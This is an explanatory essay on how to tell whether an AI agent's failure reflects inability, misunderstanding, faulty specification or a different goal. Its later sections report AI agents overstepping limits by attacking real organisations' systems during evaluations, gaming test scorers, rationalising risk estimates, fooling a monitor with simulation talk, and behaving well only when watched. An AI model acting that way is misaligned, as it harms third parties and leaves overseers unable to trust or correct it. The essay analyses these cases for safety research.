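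It seems better to treat a score of 0 in these mazes as a lack of evidence. A robot in a kitchen with no water and no dishwasher can't clean plates, so it will score 0 for cleaning plates whether or not it has that goal. We can find out more by moving it to a better-equipped kitchen. The mazes show that we can't measure every goal in every environment, but there may still be a fact about which goal the robot has.

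Other agents make the problem harder. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice race for the same cheese, and one turns away. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, its rival has to consider what the first mouse thinks the rival will do, and so on, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. The same difficulty may arise if our robot leaves plates dirty because it expects a housemate to wash them. But a question can have an answer that nobody can compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

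### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection concerns *granularity*, how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. More generally, they ask how we can distinguish a goal with several conditions from one with the same conditions and one more.

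To tell whether a robot's goal is "clear the table" or "clear the table and wash the dishes", we can see what it does with a greasy plate. But its goal might also be to wash the plates before midnight, or to wash them and stack them by size. However many tests we run, there will be a more specific description of its goal that we haven't tested.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model researchers used to study it, and several goal attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They expect many researchers to reply that goals are still a useful heuristic. They accept this, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions and use such measures only where appropriate.

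Any score does depend on which goals we compare, which environments we use and what we assume the agent believes. But this is a weaker conclusion than it sounds, because anyone who uses the assumptions in the table will get 0.47. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, yet everyone who measures it against the platform gets the same answer.

The owner's complaint also settles some of these choices. The owner wants to know whether the cleanliness of the plates affected what the robot did, and can ignore whether its goal also includes stacking them by size. People's goals have similar gaps. Someone who wants a cup of tea may have no view about the colour of the cup, but we still say they have a goal. Granularity is a serious problem only when the dispute is about the untested detail. If the robot has never seen a chipped plate, there may be no fact about whether its goal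 was clean plates or clean, undamaged ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer researchers to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first trying to define the agents' goals. An owner could learn from this whether the robot is likely to put dirty plates away again. But we would still need to attribute a goal to the robot to say that it had tried to do something else and failed.

### Looking for the goal inside

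In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call views like Dennett's *interpretationism* and contrast them with *representationalism*. According to representationalism, a system has a belief or desire only if something inside it represents the content of that belief or desire and plays the right part in causing the system's behaviour. On this view, two robots could behave identically but have different goals.

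Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, gives reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. Investigators found that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintentional cues. Better tests exposed Hans, but they would not expose a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every conversation of a given length, and it looks up each reply without understanding anything.

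A kitchen robot with a stored movement for every possible arrangement of plates, people and cupboards would pass any behavioural test for wanting clean plates. Many people would still hesitate to say that it wanted them.

An interpretationist can reply that nobody could build such a robot, because the list would be too long. A real robot that copes with kitchens its designers never foresaw must be doing something other than looking up answers. This is a good reply to the suspicion that actual robots work like Block's machine, but it doesn't show that behaviour is all there is to having a goal.

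Grzankowski has another argument that doesn't depend on imaginary machines. When we give a child or a crow a test designed for adult humans, we know that their brains resemble ours in relevant ways and that we share an evolutionary history, which supports inferring similar causes from similar behaviour. We have no such support for a language model that learned from a large part of the internet. Grzankowski is writing about intelligence, but the argument also applies to goals. If an 18-month-old and a robot both tug at a toy that won't come apart, we have better grounds for attributing a goal to the child.

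#### Information that does some work

If we look inside the robot, we need to know what to look for. Grzankowski draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who pointed out that a thing's meaning can make no difference to its effects. When a soprano sings a word that means "love" and a glass shatters, the pitch breaks the glass, and would have done so whatever the word meant.

On Dretske's account, an inner state represents a feature of the world when two conditions hold:

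1. The state reliably indicates that feature.
2. The system has come to use the state to cause some action *because* it indicates that feature.

An animal may have a brain state that occurs when there is fruit overhead. If reaching up at those times keeps getting the animal food, the brain state comes to trigger reaching. An engineer makes the equivalent connection in a thermostat. Grzankowski thinks machine learning could make such a connection without an engineer, so the internal state's meaning would not come only from the designer.

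Suppose our robot's camera system has a state that indicates grease. If the robot learned to use that state to send plates to the dishwasher, the state represents grease in Dretske's sense. If nothing in the robot uses the state, the information about grease is like the meaning of the soprano's word. We might be able to decode it, but it doesn't explain what the robot did.

A robot's goal is harder to find than its information about grease. Clean plates don't exist yet when the robot sets out to produce them, so no inner state can indicate their presence. We would need to find a state that represents the outcome and steers the robot towards it. Researchers have decoded parts of how a model represents its surroundings and its next few moves, but that falls short of finding a goal nobody knew about.

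#### Do language models want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that language models represent things. One of their examples is a model that learned Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the board. Researchers could work out from its activations what was on each square, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered those activations to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board, which suggests that it was using the activations to choose its moves.

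Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have desires and intentions. Models that write software divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something doesn't work, so it is natural to say that they want and intend things. But their objective comes from the user's prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents typically begin each session with no memory of the last. Several kinds of training and instruction also shape their behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority.

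They think the most serious threat is *instability*. A slight change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying goal. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session creates a new agent with its own goals, so that the agent playing chess today does not share the goals of the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation.

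These replies lead to opposite conclusions about whether the robot failed when it left the dishes dirty. Suppose it washes the plates when asked to "clear up after dinner" but not when asked to "clear the table". If each request creates a new agent, tonight's agent may have wanted only an empty table, in which case it succeeded. If the robot always wants to please its owner, it chose a poor way to do that and failed. If this second reply is right, we should also expect the robot to start washing the plates, however its owner words the request, once it learns that dirty ones are unwelcome.

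We can inspect a computer model far more thoroughly than a brain, which is an advantage for representationalism. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect the question to become easier for representationalists as we learn more about how models work.

#### When the inside doesn't settle it

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, doubt that looking inside a system will settle which goal it has. They argue that finding something that looks like a representation isn't enough to show that the system has the corresponding mental state. Suppose researchers find a part of a network that responds most strongly to a pattern that looks to us like a dog's snout. We supplied the label "snout", and the pattern by itself is only an arrangement of pixels. Something else has to make it a representation of snouts, and Dretske's second condition is one proposal for what that might be.

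Cappelen and Dever also argue that a system can be following a rule even if we can't find the rule at work inside it. A speaker might produce sentences by rough shortcuts, such as changing a few words in a remembered sentence. The rules of grammar have shaped these shortcuts, because the speaker drops any that keep producing ungrammatical sentences. Someone who examined the speaker's brain in mid-sentence would find only the shortcuts. They think the speaker is nevertheless following the rules of grammar.

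Animals may also reach a particular goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this conclusion about mice from a study in which the mice learned the general structure of a task and kept track of how far through it they were.

A robot might put plates in the dishwasher through a chain of habits, with no inner state that represents clean plates. A strict representationalist would have to say that it never had the goal of getting plates clean. On this view, if the same habits later led it to put greasy plates in a cupboard, it would have neither succeeded nor failed, because it would not have been trying to do anything. That conclusion is hard to accept if the robot acquired those habits only because they used to get plates clean.

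### What the frog is after

A frog snaps its tongue at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets thrown past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. It does if its visual system is for detecting flies, but not if the system is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

Several philosophers have tried to answer this from the frog's evolutionary history. Ruth Millikan asks what had to be true for the signal in the frog's brain to help its ancestors survive. Snapping helped them only when it got them food, so on her view the signal means something like "food". Karen Neander asks what the visual system evolved to respond to. In her version of the case, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured toads with this state because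 they caught more flies, but Neander holds that the state represents small, dark, moving objects rather than flies.

Jerry Fodor thought that evolutionary history could not settle whether a frog aims at flies or at small dark things. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that flew past were generally flies. A frog that went for one therefore went for the other too, and it would have had the same number of offspring whichever way we describe its target.

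These arguments were about what perceptual states represent, but we can extend them to the robot's goal. Suppose its designers rewarded it for clean plates, and it trained with a dishwasher behind every left-hand door but then found a cupboard behind one. The same problem then arises for its goal.

| Approach | What the frog's signal represents | Is the pellet a mistake? | What the robot was aiming for | Did it fail? |
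|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Yes | Clean plates | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving things | No | Plates behind the left-hand door | No |
| Fodor | History can't decide | History can't decide | History can't decide | History can't decide |

Fodor's argument still applies to robots, even though we have records of their training. The robot's designers wrote a reward function for clean plates, whereas nobody wrote down what natural selection was rewarding frogs for. But the training algorithm receives only the number that the reward function produces. If the designers had instead rewarded plates behind the left-hand door, every number in those kitchens would have been the same, and training would have produced the same robot.

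Cappelen and Dever argue that training can create aims as evolution does, though this isn't obvious. During training, network settings that score well persist into the next round, while those that score badly fade away. They think it would be unreasonably human-centred to accept that evolution can create aims through this kind of feedback but deny that training can. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that evolution works on random mutations while training adjusts a network towards a better score.

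A more serious objection is that an agent's history can lead us to attribute the wrong goal to it. On an account like Millikan's, the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach coins, even though it usually ran past them once they had moved. If training always determined an agent's goal, an agent trained with a correct reward function could never learn the wrong goal. We would have to describe every case like CoinRun as a failure to achieve the right goal, and we would predict the agent's behaviour badly.

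The best reply separates what a thing is *supposed* to do from what it is *trying* to do. The CoinRun agent was supposed to reach coins, because training shaped it for that, but it was trying to move right. This fits Hobbs and Gordon's treatment of function as a standard we can apply to things with no goals of their own. The robot with the greasy plates may likewise have fallen short of what training shaped it to do while achieving what it was trying to do.

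### Goals that people build in

People decide what to train robots for, which suggests that a robot's goals may belong to those people. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense. A minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings, does something in them by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. In Popa's view, such a system can set itself smaller goals along the way, but its main goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve it.

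Popa tries to explain who is responsible when a machine that learns does something its makers did not predict. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such cases. Popa thinks we can avoid this conclusion by asking which human goals the machine was meant to serve and which other norms it should have respected.

Suppose a Mars rover has learned its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. The fall defeats the purpose of exploring, so the design was inadequate. Popa expects the team would accept responsibility. Now suppose a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, then collides with the child and injures them. It entertained the child, as its designers intended, but it violated the norm that toys should be safe.

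If the robot's manufacturer wanted only an empty table, our robot is like the toy. It achieved the manufacturer's goal, but putting greasy plates in a cupboard violates an ordinary norm of hygiene. On Popa's account, we can therefore fault the result without deciding which goal the robot had, though we still have to choose whose goals count.

One objection is that if the goals belong to people, we should treat the machine as a mere tool. We can explain a butterfly's colours by causes alone, even though their purpose may seem to be to fool predators, and perhaps we can do the same for AI. Popa replies that we can see from a hammer's shape what it is for and how it works, but the chain of causes behind a learning system's behaviour is too long and obscure to follow. We therefore need to mention the system's goals to explain what it does and how it goes wrong.

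The CoinRun agent is a harder case. Nobody wanted it to run past the coins, so "keep moving right" was not a human goal. Popa can correctly say that the agent failed by the standard of its designers' goal. But the designers also need to know what the agent was doing instead, and they can't learn that from their own goal.

#### Can a goal from someone else be the robot's own?

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker once argued that machines cannot act, because they cannot form intentions. On this view, intending something means endorsing a thought such as "I shall wash this plate", which requires a first-person perspective. Baker held that no amount of programming could give a machine that perspective. Whatever a robot does could then only be an extension of its designer's acts.

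Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman climbing a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable time if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Berkich prefers an account based on Donald Davidson's work. Roughly, someone acts with an intention if they favour some outcome, believe that the act will bring it about, and act because of that preference and belief. An agent can meet these conditions without reflecting on itself.

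Baker also thought of programming as fixing everything a machine will do, like a toy car that follows the notches on a disc. Berkich points out that a machine can learn from its surroundings and, in effect, cut new notches for itself. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers made maps, compared routes and chose between them. Berkich calls this intention-forming of the crudest sort. Similarly, the owner gave the robot the goal of a clear table, but the robot may have formed its own plan to use the cupboard.

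Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that AI systems can have goals of their own. They answer several objections:

- *AI systems have only been through training that makes them act in certain ways.* Cappelen and Dever reply that a goal is no less real because training caused it.
- *Nothing changes for the system when it fails.* People's lives can go worse when their projects fail after their death, they argue, although nothing else changes for them.
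- *The system didn't choose its goals.* Children get many of their interests from their parents, and the interests are still theirs. A chatbot can also choose whether to play a chess position to win or to lose. It makes this choice only because someone asked it to, but people seldom have a separate reason for choosing their interests either.

Cappelen and Dever answer a related objection about meaning in the same way. Some philosophers say that AI systems have only *derived intentionality*, meaning that their states are about things only because people's thoughts and words are. They reply that much of what people think about is derived too. Someone who learns about quarks from a book can think about them only because other people gave the word "quark" its meaning.

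These are good replies to anyone who thinks that a goal must originate in the agent that has it, but they don't show that any particular system has a particular goal. Some of Cappelen and Dever's positive evidence is weak. When they asked Anthropic's model Claude what it wanted, it listed five things, including understanding its users and correcting its mistakes, but training also shapes how a model describes itself.

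If Cappelen and Dever are right, Popa's claim about whose goals a robot pursues is too strong, but the claim about responsibility can still be true. Parents may be responsible for damage their child does while pursuing the child's own aims. Similarly, the robot could have achieved its own goal of an empty table, and the manufacturer would still be responsible for the greasy plates.

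## Reaching a verdict: inability, misunderstanding, faulty specification or a different goal

Even if the manufacturer is responsible for the greasy plates, an engineer has to decide what to change. The cause may be an inability, a misunderstanding, a faulty specification or a different goal. It is also possible that nothing went wrong, because the owner is happy with the result.

### Four questions

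An engineer can usually tell these cases apart by asking four questions in order:

1. Did the person get what they wanted, including the limits they left unsaid? If so, nothing failed, even if the robot did the job in an unexpected way.
2. Can the robot do the job when someone spells out every step? If not, the diagnosis is inability.
3. Does the robot act differently once it knows the relevant facts, including what the person meant? If so, it had misunderstood.
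4. Does the result satisfy the objective that somebody wrote down for the robot? If so, the specification is faulty. If not, the robot was pursuing a different goal.

The question of ability comes early because an inability can hide what the robot wants or believes. The question of whether the written objective was faulty comes last because a faulty objective may not have affected what the robot did. If a robot rewarded for an empty table puts dirty plates in the cupboard, but starts washing them as soon as it learns what the owner meant, the reward is probably not why it used the cupboard.

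In every row of this table, the dirty plates are in the cupboard and the robot has stopped.

| Verdict | What we find | Who or what failed | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robot tried the dishwasher first, and can't open it even with step-by-step instructions | The robot, at its own goal | The gripper, the robot's training in that skill, or the dishwasher |
| Misunderstanding | The robot switches to the dishwasher after seeing a greasy plate come out of the cupboard | The robot, at its own goal | The robot's information, through a better camera, a clearer request or a question to the owner |
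| Faulty specification | The robot keeps using the cupboard, and its reward was for an empty table | Whoever wrote the reward | The reward |
| Different goal | The robot keeps using the cupboard, although its reward was for clean plates | The training, which taught the wrong goal | The training kitchens |
| Welcome surprise | The owner had guests at the door and is glad to have the plates out of sight | Nobody | Nothing |

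A misunderstanding is a commonsense failure only if an ordinary person in the robot's position would have avoided it.

Several of these faults can occur together. Suppose the robot can't open the dishwasher and was also rewarded for an empty table. If an engineer only fits a better gripper, the robot will still put dirty plates in the cupboard. The later questions are therefore worth asking even after finding that the robot lacks a skill. For instance, the engineer could leave the dishwasher open and see whether the robot uses it.

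Sometimes the engineer can't tell a misunderstanding from a different goal, but the same repair may fix both. For example, if the robot trained with a dishwasher behind every left-hand door, training it in kitchens with different layouts should correct either problem.

### The flipped block

Krakovna and colleagues' example of the flipped Lego block comes from an experiment that Popov and colleagues published in 2017. The verdict depends on who answers the first question. For someone testing a learning algorithm, the flip is a welcome surprise. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to testing algorithms on Atari games, where it doesn't matter whether the agent wins through a loophole.

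Someone who wanted stacked blocks should conclude that the specification was faulty, because the flipped block satisfied the written reward. Krakovna and colleagues also blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Their fuller description of a stack adds that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip, and that its bottom face must line up with the blue block's top face. They point out that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

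Correcting the reward might not be enough to produce a stack. Picking up a block and placing it on another is harder than flipping it, and an arm that couldn't stack would fail under the corrected reward too. We would then diagnose an inability that the first reward had hidden.

A specification can also be faulty when people do the scoring. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated hand earned a human evaluator's approval for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluator wanted a grasp but was rewarding the appearance of one. More feedback could correct this if the evaluator can tell a real grasp from an apparent one.

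Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. By their definition, a robot that learned the wrong goal because every plate in training was clean also had a faulty specification. Separating wrongly learned goals from other faulty specifications is still useful, because they need different repairs.

### What a robot could do and what it should do

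Roboticists draw a similar line between ability and alignment. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) say that alignment concerns whether the people affected think a robot should do something, not whether it could. For example, someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia. A robot that mixes them is able to clean, but it has still done something it shouldn't.

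They distinguish three kinds of misalignment. The robot's reasoning can be misaligned, as when it plans to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Its action can be misaligned even if the plan looks right, as when a robot plans to pick up a bag of chips but grips it hard and lifts it, crushing the chips. Or the reasoning and the action can disagree.

Sinha and colleagues count the crushed chips as misalignment because the result violates what the person wanted. But an engineer can't yet tell what to repair. The robot's gripper may have only one strength, which would be inability. The robot may be able to grip gently but not know that chips break. It may have been rewarded for lifting the bag, whatever happened to the contents. Or it may have learned to grip everything hard even though it was rewarded for keeping the chips intact. "Should" and "could" can therefore both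 apply, since a robot may do something it shouldn't because it couldn't do better.

A robot's behavior is harder to interpret when its reasoning and actions disagree. Suppose the robot writes "wash the plates, then put them away" and puts them away dirty. If one model plans and another controls the arm, the controller may have skipped a step, and the plan is good evidence that the goal was clean plates. But if training has taught the planner to write plans that people approve of, the plan may have had no effect on the arm. We could replace it with "leave the plates by the sink" and see whether the arm does something else. If it doesn't, we should give the plan little weight.

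Sinha and colleagues also include robots that do the right thing for the wrong reasons. A robot might wash the plates only because a supervisor is watching. The owner gets clean plates, so by the first question the robot hasn't failed. The owner would still want to know why it washed them, because it may leave the plates dirty when nobody is watching.

### How researchers assign causes

Researchers who study many robot failures need rules that different people can apply in the same way. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on ten simulated kitchen tasks in which the robot had to find something out before it could finish, such as which drawer held an object or what was written under a mug. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23% of its attempts.

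Liu and colleagues assign a cause to each unmet requirement rather than to the whole attempt. If a robot had to fetch three objects but never found one and dropped another, the attempt counts half towards each cause. For each requirement, they use fixed rules to identify the first error that the robot didn't repair. The table gives each cause's share for the three models they analysed.

| Cause | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
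|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence: the robot never looked | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision: the evidence was in view, but the robot acted against it or ignored it | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Execution: the robot chose a suitable action but carried it out badly | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Side effect: the action worked but disturbed something else | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Of these causes, execution is the closest to inability, and it explains only about a fifth of the failures. As a check, Liu and colleagues tested the physical skills separately and gave the models the information they would otherwise have had to find. The models then succeeded 72% to 81% of the time.

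This kind of test applies the second question in practice, but it can make a robot seem less capable than it is. The models opened drawers and cabinets 30% to 60% of the time in the separate tests, but in the full tasks they opened 75% to 90% of those they tried. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot well into a task has had time to get used to its controls.

The category of wrong decisions is too broad to distinguish between the other diagnoses. Liu and colleagues count evidence as observed if it appeared in at least one camera image that the model received. So if a robot had a greasy plate in view and put it in the cupboard, they would class this as a wrong decision whether the robot didn't recognise the grease, thought the cupboard would wash the plate, or was aiming only for an empty table.

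The reason a robot fails to find an object can also be unclear. In 27% to 29% of all failures, an object stayed hidden in a container that the robot never opened, although the container had usually been in view at least five times. The robot may have lost track of where it had looked, or it may have prioritized finishing over finding the object. GPT-6 Astra almost always declared its work complete by pressing a button, but only 27% of those declarations were correct. Liu and colleagues interpret declarations made when the task was unfinished as giving up, since the models could see how few moves they had left.

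Liu and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether side effects came from a lack of foresight or from accidents. In one task, robots tipped mugs to read the labels underneath, and balls rolled out onto the floor. An empty bowl for the balls was nearby, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 attempts. At least for this task, that looks more like a lack of foresight than repeated accidents.

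*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes each failed attempt to a single error, the earliest one that the robot didn't recover from and that prevented it from finishing. The robot counts as having recovered if it completes the affected step within its next three replanning attempts. A robot that drops a plate, picks it up again and then puts it in the wrong place has failed at placing, not at grasping.

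Their robot failed in 81 of 100 attempts. They attributed 53% of the failures to handling objects, 26% to moving around and stopping in a suitable position, and 21% to planning. Handling objects accounts for a much larger share of failures here than execution did for Liu and colleagues, although both groups used the same family of simulated kitchens. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues designed their tasks around hidden information, which gave the robots more opportunities to fail before they touched anything.

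Wang and colleagues also checked whether people agree about what caused a failure. Three reviewers looked at 30 of the failed attempts and were unanimous on 26. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86. This is high, but an AI system had suggested labels for the reviewers to check, which may have increased their agreement. The reviewers were also choosing between stages of a task that they could watch on video. We should expect less agreement about whether a robot's goal was to get the plates clean, because a goal can't be seen directly.

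Wang and colleagues used the diagnoses to add help where the robot had failed, leaving the model that moved it unchanged. They gave the planner summaries of demonstrations and a memory of earlier images, and had the robot check its position before reaching for anything. Success rose from 19% to 47%, and on a real robot from 5 of 20 attempts to 13 of 20.

Neither group has a category for a faulty specification or a different goal. Both assume that the written success test is correct and that the robot was trying to pass it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where the researchers wrote the test themselves, but it means we can't learn from their figures how often robots pursue the wrong goal.

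### A mistake or a fault in the model

The hardest verdicts concern agents that do harm while apparently believing that they aren't. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional company's computer. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look, but a setup error gave the models access to the internet.

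Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its instructions had given the models a false belief. Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target wasn't clear evidence of a real one. The models kept working on the task they had been set, and Anthropic saw no sign that they had a goal of their own. In terms of the four questions, this was a misunderstanding caused by a faulty specification.

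In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and reached a harsher verdict. It found two kinds of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said about them.

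The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real for only about 1% of its actions.

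Part of this gap may be reasonable. The copies saw each result without the earlier context, while the model in the incident had instructions saying there was no internet access. Someone who has good reason to think they are in a simulation *should* need more evidence to change their mind.

The model's behaviour in a second experiment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

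A simple calculation shows how an agent can be uncertain and still reckless. Suppose finishing the task is worth *G* to the agent, harming real people costs it *H*, and it thinks there is a probability *p* that the systems are real. It should continue only if

*G* > *p* × *H*

so it should stop once *p* exceeds *G*/*H*. An agent that minds the harm 20 times as much as it values finishing will stop when *p* passes 5%. One that stops only above 95% minds the harm barely more than it values finishing. In that case, the agent's uncertainty is less of a problem than how little the harm counts.

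Anthropic's researchers paused one replay and asked Mythos 5 for a probability, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it described the figure as a hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. It retreated in this way in 56% of the cases where it had acknowledged some risk, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The model seems to have adjusted its belief to fit a decision it had already made.

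There is also good evidence against the harsher reading. When the replay included a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route. A model that didn't care about harm at all would have carried on. Its behavior also resembled a lapse, because a reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

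The other models need different diagnoses. The last column of this table applies the four questions to Anthropic's evidence.

| Model | What it said about its targets | What changed its behaviour | Closest diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Notices that it had no permission | Misunderstanding of its permission, which it hardly questioned |
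| Internal research model | Part of a complete replica of the internet | Certainty that a target was real, or a permitted way to give up | Misunderstanding, which its bias towards continuing helped to maintain |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Only an unambiguous statement or a very recent reminder | A goal in which harm counted for too little, together with a misunderstanding |

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already had that information. A notice refusing permission reduced the figure to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator to 0%. The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit. The quit command didn't work because of another setup error, and the model tried to quit seven more times.

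We should therefore accept part of each reading. The instructions were faulty, and every model misunderstood something important. But Mythos 5 also continued when it had reason to doubt what it was saying, and correcting the instructions would not remove that tendency. Anthropic's evidence is limited because other language models graded many of the replays and it was assessing its own products. Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

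Besides changing the instructions, Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some were impossible, and on those the model earned its reward only by accepting that it had failed. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. A household robot might need similar training to learn to leave greasy plates by the sink and say that it can't open the dishwasher.

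### What OpenAI's agents were after

Unlike Anthropic's models, which mostly said that their actions were allowed, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 often said that theirs were not. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. The third question is easy to answer here, because the agents already knew the rules.

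To find out what the agents wanted, METR had AI systems label the reasons that 100 of them gave around the time most were joining. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the program that scored the test, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%.

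The agents' behaviour supports this reading. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the expected answers without doing the tasks. An agent that only wanted to produce the right answer could have stopped there. These agents carried on because they believed the scorer would check how they had got the answer and reject it, though OpenAI was not running that check. Their further efforts make sense only if they were trying to satisfy the scorer and held this false belief.

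METR found agents that gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which doesn't fit neatly with wanting only their own passing score. Some of them thought they had already lost their chance. Others wrote about helping their peers, and METR labeled 21 of the 100 agents as having this motive. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

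METR acknowledges that the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was one of the models involved in the attack. It also acknowledges that the labels depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of their motives.

These agents most plausibly had a different goal from the one in their instructions. The instructions required one particular method and stated that other methods would fail. But the test was also faulty. Its builders estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be beaten by the required method, and METR thinks impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. METR did not investigate the agents' training, so we don't know whether earlier rewards had taught them to aim for high scores. If so, part of the fix is to change those rewards.

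### Common errors

People can easily mistake a slip for evidence of a goal. If a robot knocks a plate off the table once, that is very little evidence that it meant to break the plate, and people who watched a video of a robot arm throwing away a thermos couldn't tell what it was aiming for. People can also infer a good goal too readily from a single action. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from its internal research model, which had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop may have been partly luck, which a single run could not have shown.

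People also excuse a different goal as clumsiness or confusion, especially when the agent supplies the excuse. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Clumsiness is a poor explanation, even if the robot offers it, when the robot can load the dishwasher, has seen that the cupboard doesn't wash anything and still uses the cupboard night after night.

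The third error is to blame the robot for a bad specification. The arm that flipped the Lego block did what its reward encouraged. Similarly, if our robot's reward was for an empty table, replacing it with a more capable robot that has the same reward will not get the plates clean. But we should check that the specification was wrong before blaming it. The CoinRun agent ran past coins even though its reward was for reaching them, so rewriting the reward would not have fixed the problem.
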